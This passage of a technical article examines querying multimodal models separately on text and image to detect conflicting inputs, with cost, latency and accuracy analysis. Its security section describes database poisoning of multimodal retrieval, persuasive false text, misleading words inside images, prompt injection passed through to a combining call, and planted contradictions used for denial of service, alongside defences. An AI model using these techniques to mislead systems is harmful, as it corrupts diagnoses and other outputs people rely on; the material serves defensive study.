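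A system could answer more of these questions by using the text to write a follow-up question about the image. After reading in the caption that the winner was on the left, it could ask, "What colour is the shirt of the runner on the left?" The image-only call would answer "red" without seeing the caption. But that answer would no longer be an independent check on the caption. If the caption had swapped the two runners, the follow-up question would carry that error into the image call, and the system would confidently describe the wrong person.

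A detailed account of a false text may also lead the combining call to accept the text as true, as happened with some of Lai and Huang's arbiters. Short factual reports reduce this risk but are more likely to leave out necessary details.

### Adding a joint answer as a third vote

Another fix is to run a joint prompt as well and combine all three answers. The joint call has access to the synergy, but a majority vote can discard its answer. With the skunk meme, a joint answer of "offensive" would lose two to one against the separate answers of "not offensive". With the lamp, if the joint answer is always right and the separate answers are random, the majority is right 75% of the time, compared with 100% for the joint answer alone. Letting calls abstain solves the lamp example but not the meme, where both separate answers are confident.

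Comparing the three answers separately and looking at their pattern is more informative. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* uses the same patterns in answers from different people, who see one input, the other or both, to estimate the kind of information in a dataset. A model's answers are harder to interpret than people's, as the last column of the table shows.

| Text only | Image only | Both | Interpretation if the answers are accurate | Other explanations with a model |
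|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Redundant information | Both inputs misread in the same way |
| A | B | A | Unique information in the text | Conflict in which the model followed the text |
| A | B | B | Unique information in the image | Conflict in which the model followed the image |
| A | A | B | Synergy | Misreading caused by having both inputs |
| A | B | C | Synergy, for example from sarcasm | One or more plain mistakes |

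The main danger is in the rows where the joint answer matches only one input. For example, GPT-4o's joint answers on convexity strongly favoured the altered formula. If the joint answer were counted as a vote, a tie between plot and formula would usually become a two-to-one majority for the formula, with no new evidence to support it. The result would then be decided by the same modality bias that separate querying was meant to avoid.

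A safer rule would rely less on the joint answer. When the separate answers contradict each other, the system would keep the mismatch label, and the joint call could suggest a reason, such as sarcasm or a difference in time. When both separate calls return "cannot tell", the system would use the joint answer. When the separate answers agree but the joint answer differs, the system would refer the case to a person. This would catch the skunk meme if the joint call interpreted it correctly, but it would also add false alarms whenever the joint call was wrong. No one appears to have published a test of this rule, and GPT-5-mini's results on the new memes suggest that the joint call could often be wrong.

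### Checking whether a task needs both inputs

Developers can find out how often these problems arise by having people answer a sample of real questions. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* describes two ways to do this. In the first, different people answer from the text, the image, or both. In the second, each person answers from one input, then sees the other and says whether their answer changes. If people often need both inputs to answer, a more accurate model won't fix the problems with separate querying.

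In this procedure, people also rate their confidence from 0 to 5, which helps distinguish an answer from a guess. On two sets of questions about images, average confidence was as low as 0.43 and 0.33 with only one input, but 5 with both inputs.

Raters scored the synergy of those two sets at 4.97 and 4.76 out of 5, but this doesn't show that separate querying would fail on questions about images. The "text" in these sets was the question itself, so people who saw only the image didn't know what to answer, and the others had only the question. Separate querying includes the question in both calls. A useful check would therefore show everyone the question and withhold only the caption, report or image.

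## Protection against deliberately misleading inputs

Someone who alters an input on purpose can choose the alteration most likely to get past a check. For example, if a model often mistakes one lung condition for another, a false report that names the second condition will often match the model's image-only answer. Detection rates measured on random or accidental conflicts may therefore overestimate how often the check catches deliberate ones.

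### Four kinds of manipulation

Suppose a patient has no pneumonia, and the original report and X-ray both support this. If the model reads every input accurately, there are four cases:

| What someone alters | Text-only answer | Image-only answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the report, to get a false diagnosis | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | "Mismatch" |
| Only the X-ray, to get a false diagnosis | No pneumonia | Pneumonia | "Mismatch" |
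| Both, consistently | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | "Pneumonia", with no warning |
| Either one, to stop the system from answering | One of the two answers | The other answer | "Mismatch" |

Querying a model separately on an X-ray and its report can detect a false statement in the report only if the X-ray also contains the relevant information. For example, this method can't detect a false statement about the patient's allergies, because an X-ray doesn't show them.

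Altered images can also mislead models. In *Vis-Poison* (2026), images planted in a database led GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to give the attacker's answer in about 41% to 63% of cases. Across six models, the attack worked better on questions that the models were less able to answer from their own knowledge. Comparing such an image with an accurate text would reveal a contradiction, but only if the text answered the same question.

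Some alterations to images are too slight for people to see, so a doctor who checked the mismatch might find clear lungs in both the report and the X-ray and dismiss the warning as a false alarm. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that defences can't assume which input an attacker has compromised. A mismatch label avoids that assumption, unlike a rule that always prefers the X-ray.

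Comparing the answers can't reveal an attack that alters both inputs to support the same false answer. In *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), a few malicious image–text pairs in a database of 481,782 were enough to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet give the attacker's answer at least 94% of the time. The protection added by separate querying therefore depends on who controls the inputs. A hospital's reports and X-rays may come from different departments, so an attacker would need access to both, whereas the author of a news post usually chooses both the words and the picture.

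In the fourth case, the attacker plants a contradiction so that the system will detect it and issue a warning. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) lists denial of service among attackers' possible aims. A better model offers no protection, because it detects the planted contradiction more reliably. Picking an answer automatically would keep the system running, but the result could then be based on a false report or X-ray.

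Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, so referring every mismatch to a person has its own risk. Recording each input's source would at least help staff notice when many mismatches come from the same place.

### Persuasive false text

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, measured how easily false text can override an image. They started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly. For each question, they chose a plausible wrong option, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote messages arguing for it. The messages used repetition, a seemingly logical argument, a claim of expertise or an emotional appeal.

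After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%, a drop the paper gives as "over 48.2%". The table shows accuracy in percent for the four proprietary models and the average for all 11. The last column gives the average when the prompt also included a warning to check the image carefully.

| Model | Repetition | Argument | Expertise | Emotion | Average | Average with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
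| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 84.6 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| All 11 models | 50.9 | 43.5 | 51.3 | 61.5 | 51.7 | Not tested |

The first message caused most of the drop in accuracy, and up to three more lowered it further. Models could also become very confident in the false answer, as InternVL3-8B often did when it changed its answer.

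These figures may not apply to an ordinary false caption. The messages addressed the model directly and insisted that the correct answer was wrong, so the test partly measures how easily pressure from a user changes a model's answer. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might have made some of them less susceptible.

Withholding the misleading message from the image-only call would restore the conditions under which every model answered all 920 questions correctly. However, that perfect score results from how the researchers chose the questions. On the original 2,000 questions, accuracy ranged from 73.9% for GPT-4o mini to 91.8% for InternVL3-8B. If the text-only call always gave the false answer, separate querying would detect the conflict whenever the image-only answer was correct, and so in at least 74% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. This range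 is a new calculation from the accuracy figures, not a test result.

The text-only call would still accept the false message. An arbiter that reads the original message could also accept it, as some of Lai and Huang's arbiters did with false text. Withholding the message doesn't help if the attacker's claim is in the question, because both calls receive the question.

### Words inside the picture

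Separate querying divides the inputs by format rather than source, so the image-only call still receives any words in the picture. An attacker who can edit the picture can therefore insert a false claim, or an instruction to the model, into a call meant to exclude outside text.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces part of the problem to CLIP, a component that many vision-language models use to convert images into a form they can process. Irrelevant words in a picture can shift CLIP's representation towards their meaning and away from what the picture shows. Changing the prompt can't undo this, because the distortion occurs when CLIP processes the image. Adjusting CLIP directly, without further training, substantially improved models' accuracy on questions about images with misleading words.

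*SIGNPOST-BENCH* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on estimating where a photograph was taken, a task in which signs and scenery can point to different places. The benchmark has 5,111 photographs, each in five versions: the original, one with selected words removed, and three with replacement words that fit the location, are unrelated to it or point somewhere else.

Words that pointed to the wrong place increased the median error from 282 km to 1,347 km. The researchers also score each estimate as 100 × exp(−0.005d), where d is the error in kilometres, so a perfect estimate scores 100 and one 138 km off scores about 50. The table's last column gives the percentage of estimates within 50 km of the false location, counting only photographs for which the researchers could find that location's coordinates.

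| Model | Original words | Words removed | Conflicting words | Near false location (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.0 | 50.2 | 44.4 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 34.5 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.3 | 32.0 | 25.9 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5 | 43.2 | 36.9 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.4 | 28.4 | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Average of all 20 | 47.1 | 37.7 | 29.9 | 13.2 |

The newer models also did worse with conflicting words. Masking all the words in a picture would avoid some of these errors, but it would lower accuracy when the words are genuine. A system could make a second image-only call with the words masked and compare the two answers, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

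In an extension of the study, Li and colleagues asked two models whether the words in a picture were consistent with the scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 35.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o mini 13.9%. Neither figure covers false alarms on unaltered pictures. The researchers didn't run this test on the newer models.

The results also depended heavily on the prompt. In another test, the models had to list the visual and textual evidence, judge whether it was consistent and estimate the location. GPT-4o mini then found more conflicts (32.8%) than Gemini 2.5 Flash (14.2%). A prompt that warned of possible conflicts raised Gemini's rate to 49.0% but lowered GPT-4o mini's to 19.3%.

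Separate querying alone wouldn't detect a conflict between a sign and the scenery in the same image, because both go into the same call. If the model bases its answer on a false sign and the caption names the real city, the system should report a mismatch between the image and the caption, but the warning won't show that the image contradicts itself.

### What the combining call reads

The combining call in *Mixed Signals* reads answers that other calls produced from untrusted material. If a report contains an instruction, the text-only call might copy it into its answer. The combining call might then follow that instruction and return an ordinary answer instead of "Mismatch". This is a form of prompt injection, in which an instruction in outside material diverts a model from its task.

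Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, protect against malicious inputs by restricting what one model can pass to another. One model reads the untrusted material but can't take actions. The model that does take actions receives only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, which can't contain instructions as free text can. They applied the method to agents for shopping, scheduling meetings and fixing software, and report that the success rate of prompt injection fell to zero.

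For the X-ray file, each call could return only "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and ordinary code could compare the labels. An injected instruction could then at most cause a wrong label. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about a system that searches files for invoices. A malicious file can cause the model to mark it as an invoice, but an attacker could get the same result by substituting a real invoice. Similarly, a false report can produce the answer "yes" without any hidden instruction.

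Fixed labels therefore protect the comparison but don't ensure that the answers are true. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude merely false or misleading inputs from the attacks they try to prevent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that, even when the sequence of steps is fixed in advance, untrusted content can influence the result through the answers those steps use.

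Software has to reject any answer that isn't on the list, because an injected instruction might override the prompt's request for a one-word answer.

For open-ended questions, an injected instruction could still mislead a separate judge. But if the judge can return only "same", "compatible" or "contradictory", the next step receives only one of those three labels. Fixed labels leave out explanations and details, which some questions require.

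The system can still store the full answers for a doctor who reviews the mismatch, without passing them to the combining call. The stored answers are then much like the "opaque variables" that Jacob and colleagues describe.

The shopping agent built by Jacob and colleagues also converts each product review into two scores from 0 to 10 and takes the median of each score across reviews, so one malicious review among many has little effect. A system with one text and one image lacks this protection because it has only two answers, with no majority to outweigh a false one.

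### Checks tested against an informed adversary

A defence may work well against existing attacks but fail once an attacker knows how it works. According to *MMCert* (2024), strong attacks designed for a particular defence have broken most defences that lack a mathematical guarantee. *MMCert* instead combines predictions from many partial samples of the inputs, which guarantees robustness within certain limits.

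*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) tested a consistency check against an adversary with full knowledge of it. The system asks a model to describe an image, generates a new image from the description and compares the two. If someone has subtly altered the input image to make the model describe something else, the new image should look different from it. To compare the images, the system uses several randomly chosen encoders, which are models that convert an image into numbers, and slightly changes each encoder every time. This prevents the adversary from tuning the altered image to one fixed check.

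Detection accuracy was about 95% with three encoders at the low and medium levels of random change, and above 98% with seven or more encoders at every level. But the test used only 10 pairs of an image and a false target. Even perfect detection on 10 independent pairs would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true detection rate is above about 74%.

*MirrorCheck* also compares the image with the model's own description rather than with a text supplied by someone else. It would probably miss an unaltered photograph of the wrong patient, because an accurate description would match the photograph.

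In tests against attackers who hadn't adapted to the defence, Fares and colleagues also tried sending each image to five models and flagging it if the responses differed substantially. This simpler check scored between 57% and 70% on sets in which half the images were altered, compared with 67% to 99% for the version of *MirrorCheck* with random encoders. The five models all received the same image, so the result doesn't directly measure separate querying, but it shows that disagreement between answers can be a weak sign of tampering.

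*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and similar systems, describes research in which training a model to resist attacks on one type of input made it less robust to attacks on others. Developers who use the same model for both the image and text queries should therefore retest its text-only answers after training it to resist altered images.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of separate querying against an adversary who knows the prompts and the combination rule. Such a test should report results for each of the four cases, because a system could catch every false report and still be easy to shut down with planted contradictions.

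## Cost compared with a single joint prompt

Separate querying, as in *Mixed Signals*, takes three model calls but usually costs less than three times as much as a joint prompt. Each part of the file goes to only one of the first two calls, so most of the extra cost comes from the additional answers.

### Tokens and prices

Companies that sell access to models charge for each token the model reads (input) and, at a higher rate, for each token it writes (output). Let q be the number of tokens in the question and its instructions, t the number in the text, v the number in the image and a the number in an answer.

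| Call | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint prompt | q + t + v | a |
| Text-only | q + t | a |
| Image-only | q + v | a |
| Combining | q + 2a | a |

The last three calls together read 3q + t + v + 2a tokens and write 3a. The image counts only once because OpenAI and its competitors bill for an image in each request that contains it, and the text-only and combining calls don't include the image.

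If an output token costs r times as much as an input token, the extra cost of separate querying, measured in input tokens, is

2q + 2a + 2ra.

The table shows a worked example with q = 100, t = 600, v = 1,000, a = 200 and r = 5. These figures and the other cost estimates below are new calculations, not measurements.

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost in input tokens | Relative cost |
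|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint prompt | 1,700 | 200 | 2,700 | 1.00 |
| Separate querying, code compares | 1,800 | 400 | 3,800 | 1.41 |
| Separate querying, model compares | 2,300 | 600 | 5,300 | 1.96 |

The extra cost doesn't depend on t or v, so the relative cost falls as the text gets longer or the image gets larger. It also falls when answers are short. With answers of 10 tokens, separate querying costs 1.18 times as much as a joint prompt, or 1.09 times if code compares the answers. The fixed labels that protect the comparison from injected instructions also reduce the cost, because they are short.

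Long reasoning has the opposite effect. Suppose the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the company bills them as output, and the system passes on only the answers. Separate querying then costs 2.8 times as much as a joint prompt.

Output tokens commonly cost five times as much as input tokens. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40. Anthropic charged $2 and $10 for Claude Sonnet 5. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, 10,000 pairs like the one in the example would cost $54 with joint prompting, $76 with two separate calls and a comparison in code, and $106 with all three calls.

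#### How many tokens an image uses

The number of tokens in an image depends on its size and the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI divides the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies the number of squares by 1.2. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels uses 1,229 tokens, which cost about half a cent at the price of $4 per million tokens listed in OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude models use squares of 28 by 28 pixels with no multiplier, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels uses 1,296 tokens. The 1,000 tokens in the example correspond to a slightly smaller image.

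Large images can use many more. Anthropic's recent models shrink any image that would exceed 4,784 tokens. At that size, with the other figures unchanged, separate querying costs 1.40 times as much as a joint prompt. By default, GPT-6 Astra keeps an image of 3,000 by 3,000 pixels at full size, which takes 10,604 tokens. The "high" detail setting shrinks the image and limits it to 3,000 tokens. Shrinking an image saves money but can erase small details, and separate querying depends on an accurate image-only answer. (Both companies advise against relying on their models to interpret complex scans such as CTs, so the hospital file is only an illustration here.)

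A model with a low price per token can use many more tokens for the same image. Under OpenAI's rules for older models, a 1,024-pixel square image uses 765 tokens with GPT-4o but 25,501 with GPT-4o mini. At GPT-4o mini's token count and the same five-to-one price ratio, separate querying would cost only about 10% more than a joint prompt.

#### Discounts

If a system sends several questions about the same file, it can store the text and image in the provider's cache instead of paying full price for them each time. With GPT-6.2 Sol, cached input costs a twentieth of the normal price, although storing it for 30 minutes costs 25% more than reading it once. Anthropic also charges a twentieth of the normal price for cached input with Claude Opus 5.5.

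Caching makes both methods cheaper but increases the relative cost of separate querying, because it doesn't reduce the cost of the additional answers. Once the example's text and image are cached, each further question costs the equivalent of 1,180 input tokens with a joint prompt and 3,780 with separate querying, or 3.2 times as much.

Batch processing suits archives and other material that can wait. Anthropic charges half the standard price for Claude Mythos 5.1 input and output in a batch. A hospital checking old files this way could run all three calls for about the price of one joint prompt at the standard rate.

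### Waiting time

The text-only and image-only calls can run at the same time, but the combining call has to wait for both. The total wait is therefore

max(text-only time, image-only time) + combining time.

Suppose a joint prompt takes 4 seconds, the image-only call 3.5, the text-only call 3 and the combining call 2.5. Separate querying then takes 6 seconds if the image and text calls run in parallel, or 9 if all three calls run one after another. If code compares the answers in place of the combining call, the parallel version takes about 3.5 seconds, slightly less than the joint prompt.

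In the closest available measurement, Lai and Huang's witness and arbiter calls, run in sequence, took about 1.5 times as long as a joint prompt. The total was probably less than double because the witness's reports were only about 100 tokens long and the arbiter had no image to process. Separate querying also has two stages when the first two calls run in parallel, so 1.5 is a reasonable first guess. The ratio could be higher, though, because the answers in *Mixed Signals* include explanations and may be longer than the witness's reports, and because the first stage lasts as long as the slower of its two calls.

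Running calls in parallel doesn't reduce the number of tokens. OpenAI limits how many tokens a customer can use per minute and counts image tokens towards the limit, so a system that checks many files at once may still have to queue.

### Using the extra calls only when needed

A router is a rule that decides which cases need the more compute-intensive procedure. Lai and Huang tested one on saved answers from five models. The cases included normal and strange images and true, false and irrelevant text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

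| Model | Always joint | Always full procedure | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 36.8 | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 65.3 | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3 | 70.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 74.3 | 69.6 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 52.1 | 75.9 | 70.9 |
| Average | 55.8 | 75.3 | 71.3 |

On average, the router was 4 percentage points less accurate than always using the full procedure. An ideal router, which always picked the better of the two saved answers, would have reached 82.2% accuracy. Picking this way requires access to the correct answers, so this figure is only an upper limit on what a better rule could achieve.

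For every model, using one of the two methods for every case beat using the router. Choosing the better method for each model gives an average of 76.2%. This average is slightly optimistic because it uses the same results to choose the method and to score it, but it suggests that developers should first find out which method suits their model.

It is difficult to predict how much a model will gain from the full procedure without testing it. Lai and Huang tried to do so by comparing each model's accuracy with and without false text, but their predictions had a correlation of only 0.45 with the actual gains across just six models. They recommend testing a small sample that matches both the model and the source of the text.

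A router also has to save more than it costs. Suppose it runs a joint prompt on every file and then uses separate querying on a share s of them. At the prices in the example, the average cost is 1 + 1.96s times that of a joint prompt. This is cheaper than using separate querying on every file only if s is below 49%, or below 29% if code compares the answers.

The first step can also limit how many conflicts the system catches. With GPT-4o on graph connectivity, the verbalized prompt detected about 41% of the conflicts. A router that queried the inputs separately only for files flagged by that prompt would miss the other 59%.

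### What a better prompt can do

A single call can provide some of the benefit of extra calls. Lai and Huang tried several other prompts on GPT-5.1, using the same strange images and false texts as before. GPT-5.1 had scored 7.9% on these with the joint prompt and 84.2% with the full procedure.

| Method | Calls | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the image, then answer in a second call | 2 | 11.8 |
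| Describe the image, then answer in the same call | 1 | 24.5 |
| Draft an answer, then check it against the image | 2 | 43.9 |
| Compare the image and text step by step | 1 | 48.1 |
| Warn that the text may be invented | 1 | 48.5 |
| Ignore the text if it conflicts with the image | 1 | 57.3 |
| List the evidence from each source, then answer | 1 | 73.5 |

The best of these prompts instructs the model to list the relevant visual evidence, list what the text claims, state whether the two conflict, and then answer, giving priority to the image if they do. With one call, it achieved most of the full procedure's gain but was still about 11 percentage points less accurate than that procedure.

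The 11.8% result shows that adding a second call is not enough to fix the problem, but because the prompts also differ, it doesn't show that isolating the image from the text would fix it. In the two-call description method, the final prompt lets the model decide how to settle a conflict, while the arbiter's prompt favours the witness's report. With the arbiter's prompt, GPT-5.1 reached 63.7% even when the witness was given the false text, so much of the difference must come from the instructions.

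The number of calls also doesn't predict cost well. A prompt that asks the model to list the evidence costs 1.37 times as much as an ordinary joint prompt if the list doubles the output from 200 to 400 tokens. Lai and Huang's full procedure costs about 1.26 times as much if the witness writes 100 tokens and the arbiter 200. Drafting an answer and then checking it costs 2.07 times as much, because the second call includes the image again.

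Listing the evidence has an advantage for questions that need both inputs, because the model can look at the image again after reading the text. It also produces a statement about whether the sources conflict, which could serve as a mismatch label. But Lai and Huang scored only the final answers, so the test doesn't show how often those statements were right. They also ran this prompt only on GPT-5.1. In *Mixed Signals*, GPT-4o still missed most of the connectivity conflicts when given a chain-of-thought prompt with similar steps.

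### Training a model to notice conflicts

Training moves most of the cost to before deployment. Afterwards, the model needs only a joint prompt for each file.

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called MMMC (Multimodal Modality Conflict) to test this. They took photographs and questions from an existing collection and had GPT-4o mini change an object, attribute or relationship in each question so that it contradicted the photograph. Human annotators checked the results. The dataset has 18,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples.

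The study compared three remedies. The first is a prompt that tells the model to check whether the image contains what the question mentions. The second is supervised fine-tuning, which here used 10,000 examples to train the model to reproduce reference answers. The third is reinforcement learning, which used 1,000 examples. The model writes its own answers, and a separate model with 70 billion parameters judges whether each one agrees with the reference. The reward is +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.

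The table gives the percentage of answers that wrongly accepted something absent from the image, with GPT-4o as the judge. Lower is better.

| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6 | 60.0 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
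| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 57.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

Reinforcement learning gave the lowest rate for every model that Zhang and colleagues trained. The prompt, which takes the least compute of the remedies, helped LLaVA-NeXT and the larger Qwen model but made the smaller Qwen model much worse.

InstructBLIP's results varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between runs. During training, it also began to write long, repetitive and irrelevant answers. Such answers lower the error rate without making the model useful, because an answer that doesn't address the question can't accept a false premise. InstructBLIP also lost about half its performance on one general benchmark after fine-tuning, and about three-quarters on two others after reinforcement learning. Qwen2-VL-7B lost almost no performance on most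 tasks.

These results don't translate directly into detection rates for separate querying. MMMC tests questions with false premises, not conflicting texts. It also contains only conflicts, so its hallucination rate doesn't measure how often a trained model would reject a valid question. The general benchmarks check this only indirectly.

Training also requires access that separate querying doesn't. Zhang and colleagues needed models whose parameters they could change. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, though existing users can continue for some months, so a developer who depends on its latest models may not be able to train them.

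If training is possible, savings on calls cover its cost only at high volume. In the example, using a joint prompt instead of three calls saves about half a cent per file at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices. If preparing the examples and training the model cost $5,000 (an invented figure), a company would have to check about 960,000 files to recover that. Better accuracy could justify the expense sooner.

### Reading the model's internal signals

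A model may represent a conflict internally without mentioning it in the answer. In principle, a system could detect that representation during a joint prompt and issue a warning without further model calls.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for such a signal in LLaVA-OneVision-7B using linear probes. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers inside one layer of the model, called activations, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If h is the list of activations and w the list of weights, the probe's score is

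w · h + b,

where b is a constant. Developers learn w and b from examples with known labels, then choose a score above which the system issues a warning. Calculating the score takes very little work compared with running the model.

Nguyen and colleagues used a probe to detect a conflict signal in the model's middle layers. The attention patterns linked to detecting a conflict diverged from those linked to resolving it at different stages of the network, which suggests that detection and resolution are separate processes.

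The finding shows that the information is present in one model. To use the probe in a hospital, developers would still need its false-alarm and detection rates on their own files. A probe trained on colours, for example, might not recognise a conflict over a diagnosis. An internal measure also did poorly in the study of videos with misleading words, though that study used a small specialised model.

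The probe also needs the model's activations, which users of commercial models normally can't see, so it is mainly an option for people who run open models on their own computers. They would still need labelled examples of matched and conflicting pairs, but they could leave the model's parameters unchanged and so avoid the losses on other tasks that training the model can cause.

### The cost of checking warnings

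When people review the warnings, their time can cost far more than the model calls. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 files, 2% of which contain a conflict, and each review costs $5 in staff time. The table combines GPT-6.2 Sol's prices with the error rates implied by GPT-4o's scores on graph connectivity, because error rates for newer models were not available.

| | Verbalized prompt | Separate querying |
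|---|---|---|
| Conflicts caught, out of 200 | 82 | 158 |
| False alarms | 490 | 1,568 |
| Cost of model calls | $54 | $106 |
| Cost of reviews | $2,860 | $8,630 |
| Total | $2,914 | $8,736 |

Model calls make up only about 1% of the total cost of separate querying. The method catches 76 more conflicts than the verbalized prompt for an extra $5,822, or about $77 each. It is worth the money if a missed conflict would cost more than that, which is likely for a wrong diagnosis but perhaps not for a wrong picture on a product page.

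Paying for a more accurate model may therefore save money. GPT-6.2 Astra would raise the cost of the calls from $106 to $424. Each percentage point off the false-alarm rate would save $490 in reviews, so the more expensive model would pay for itself if it lowered that rate by about two-thirds of a point and still caught as many conflicts.

A cheaper option is to use the stronger model only on the 1,726 files with a warning. Repeating all three calls on those files would cost about $73, which the savings from dismissing 15 false alarms would cover. The second check might also dismiss real conflicts, so developers would have to measure how often that happens.

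The price of tokens matters much more if no one reviews the warnings. For example, a shopping site might automatically hide any product page flagged for a mismatch. For 10 million pages, the calls would cost $54,000 with joint prompting and $106,000 with separate querying. False alarms would still do harm, because each one would hide a correct page from customers.
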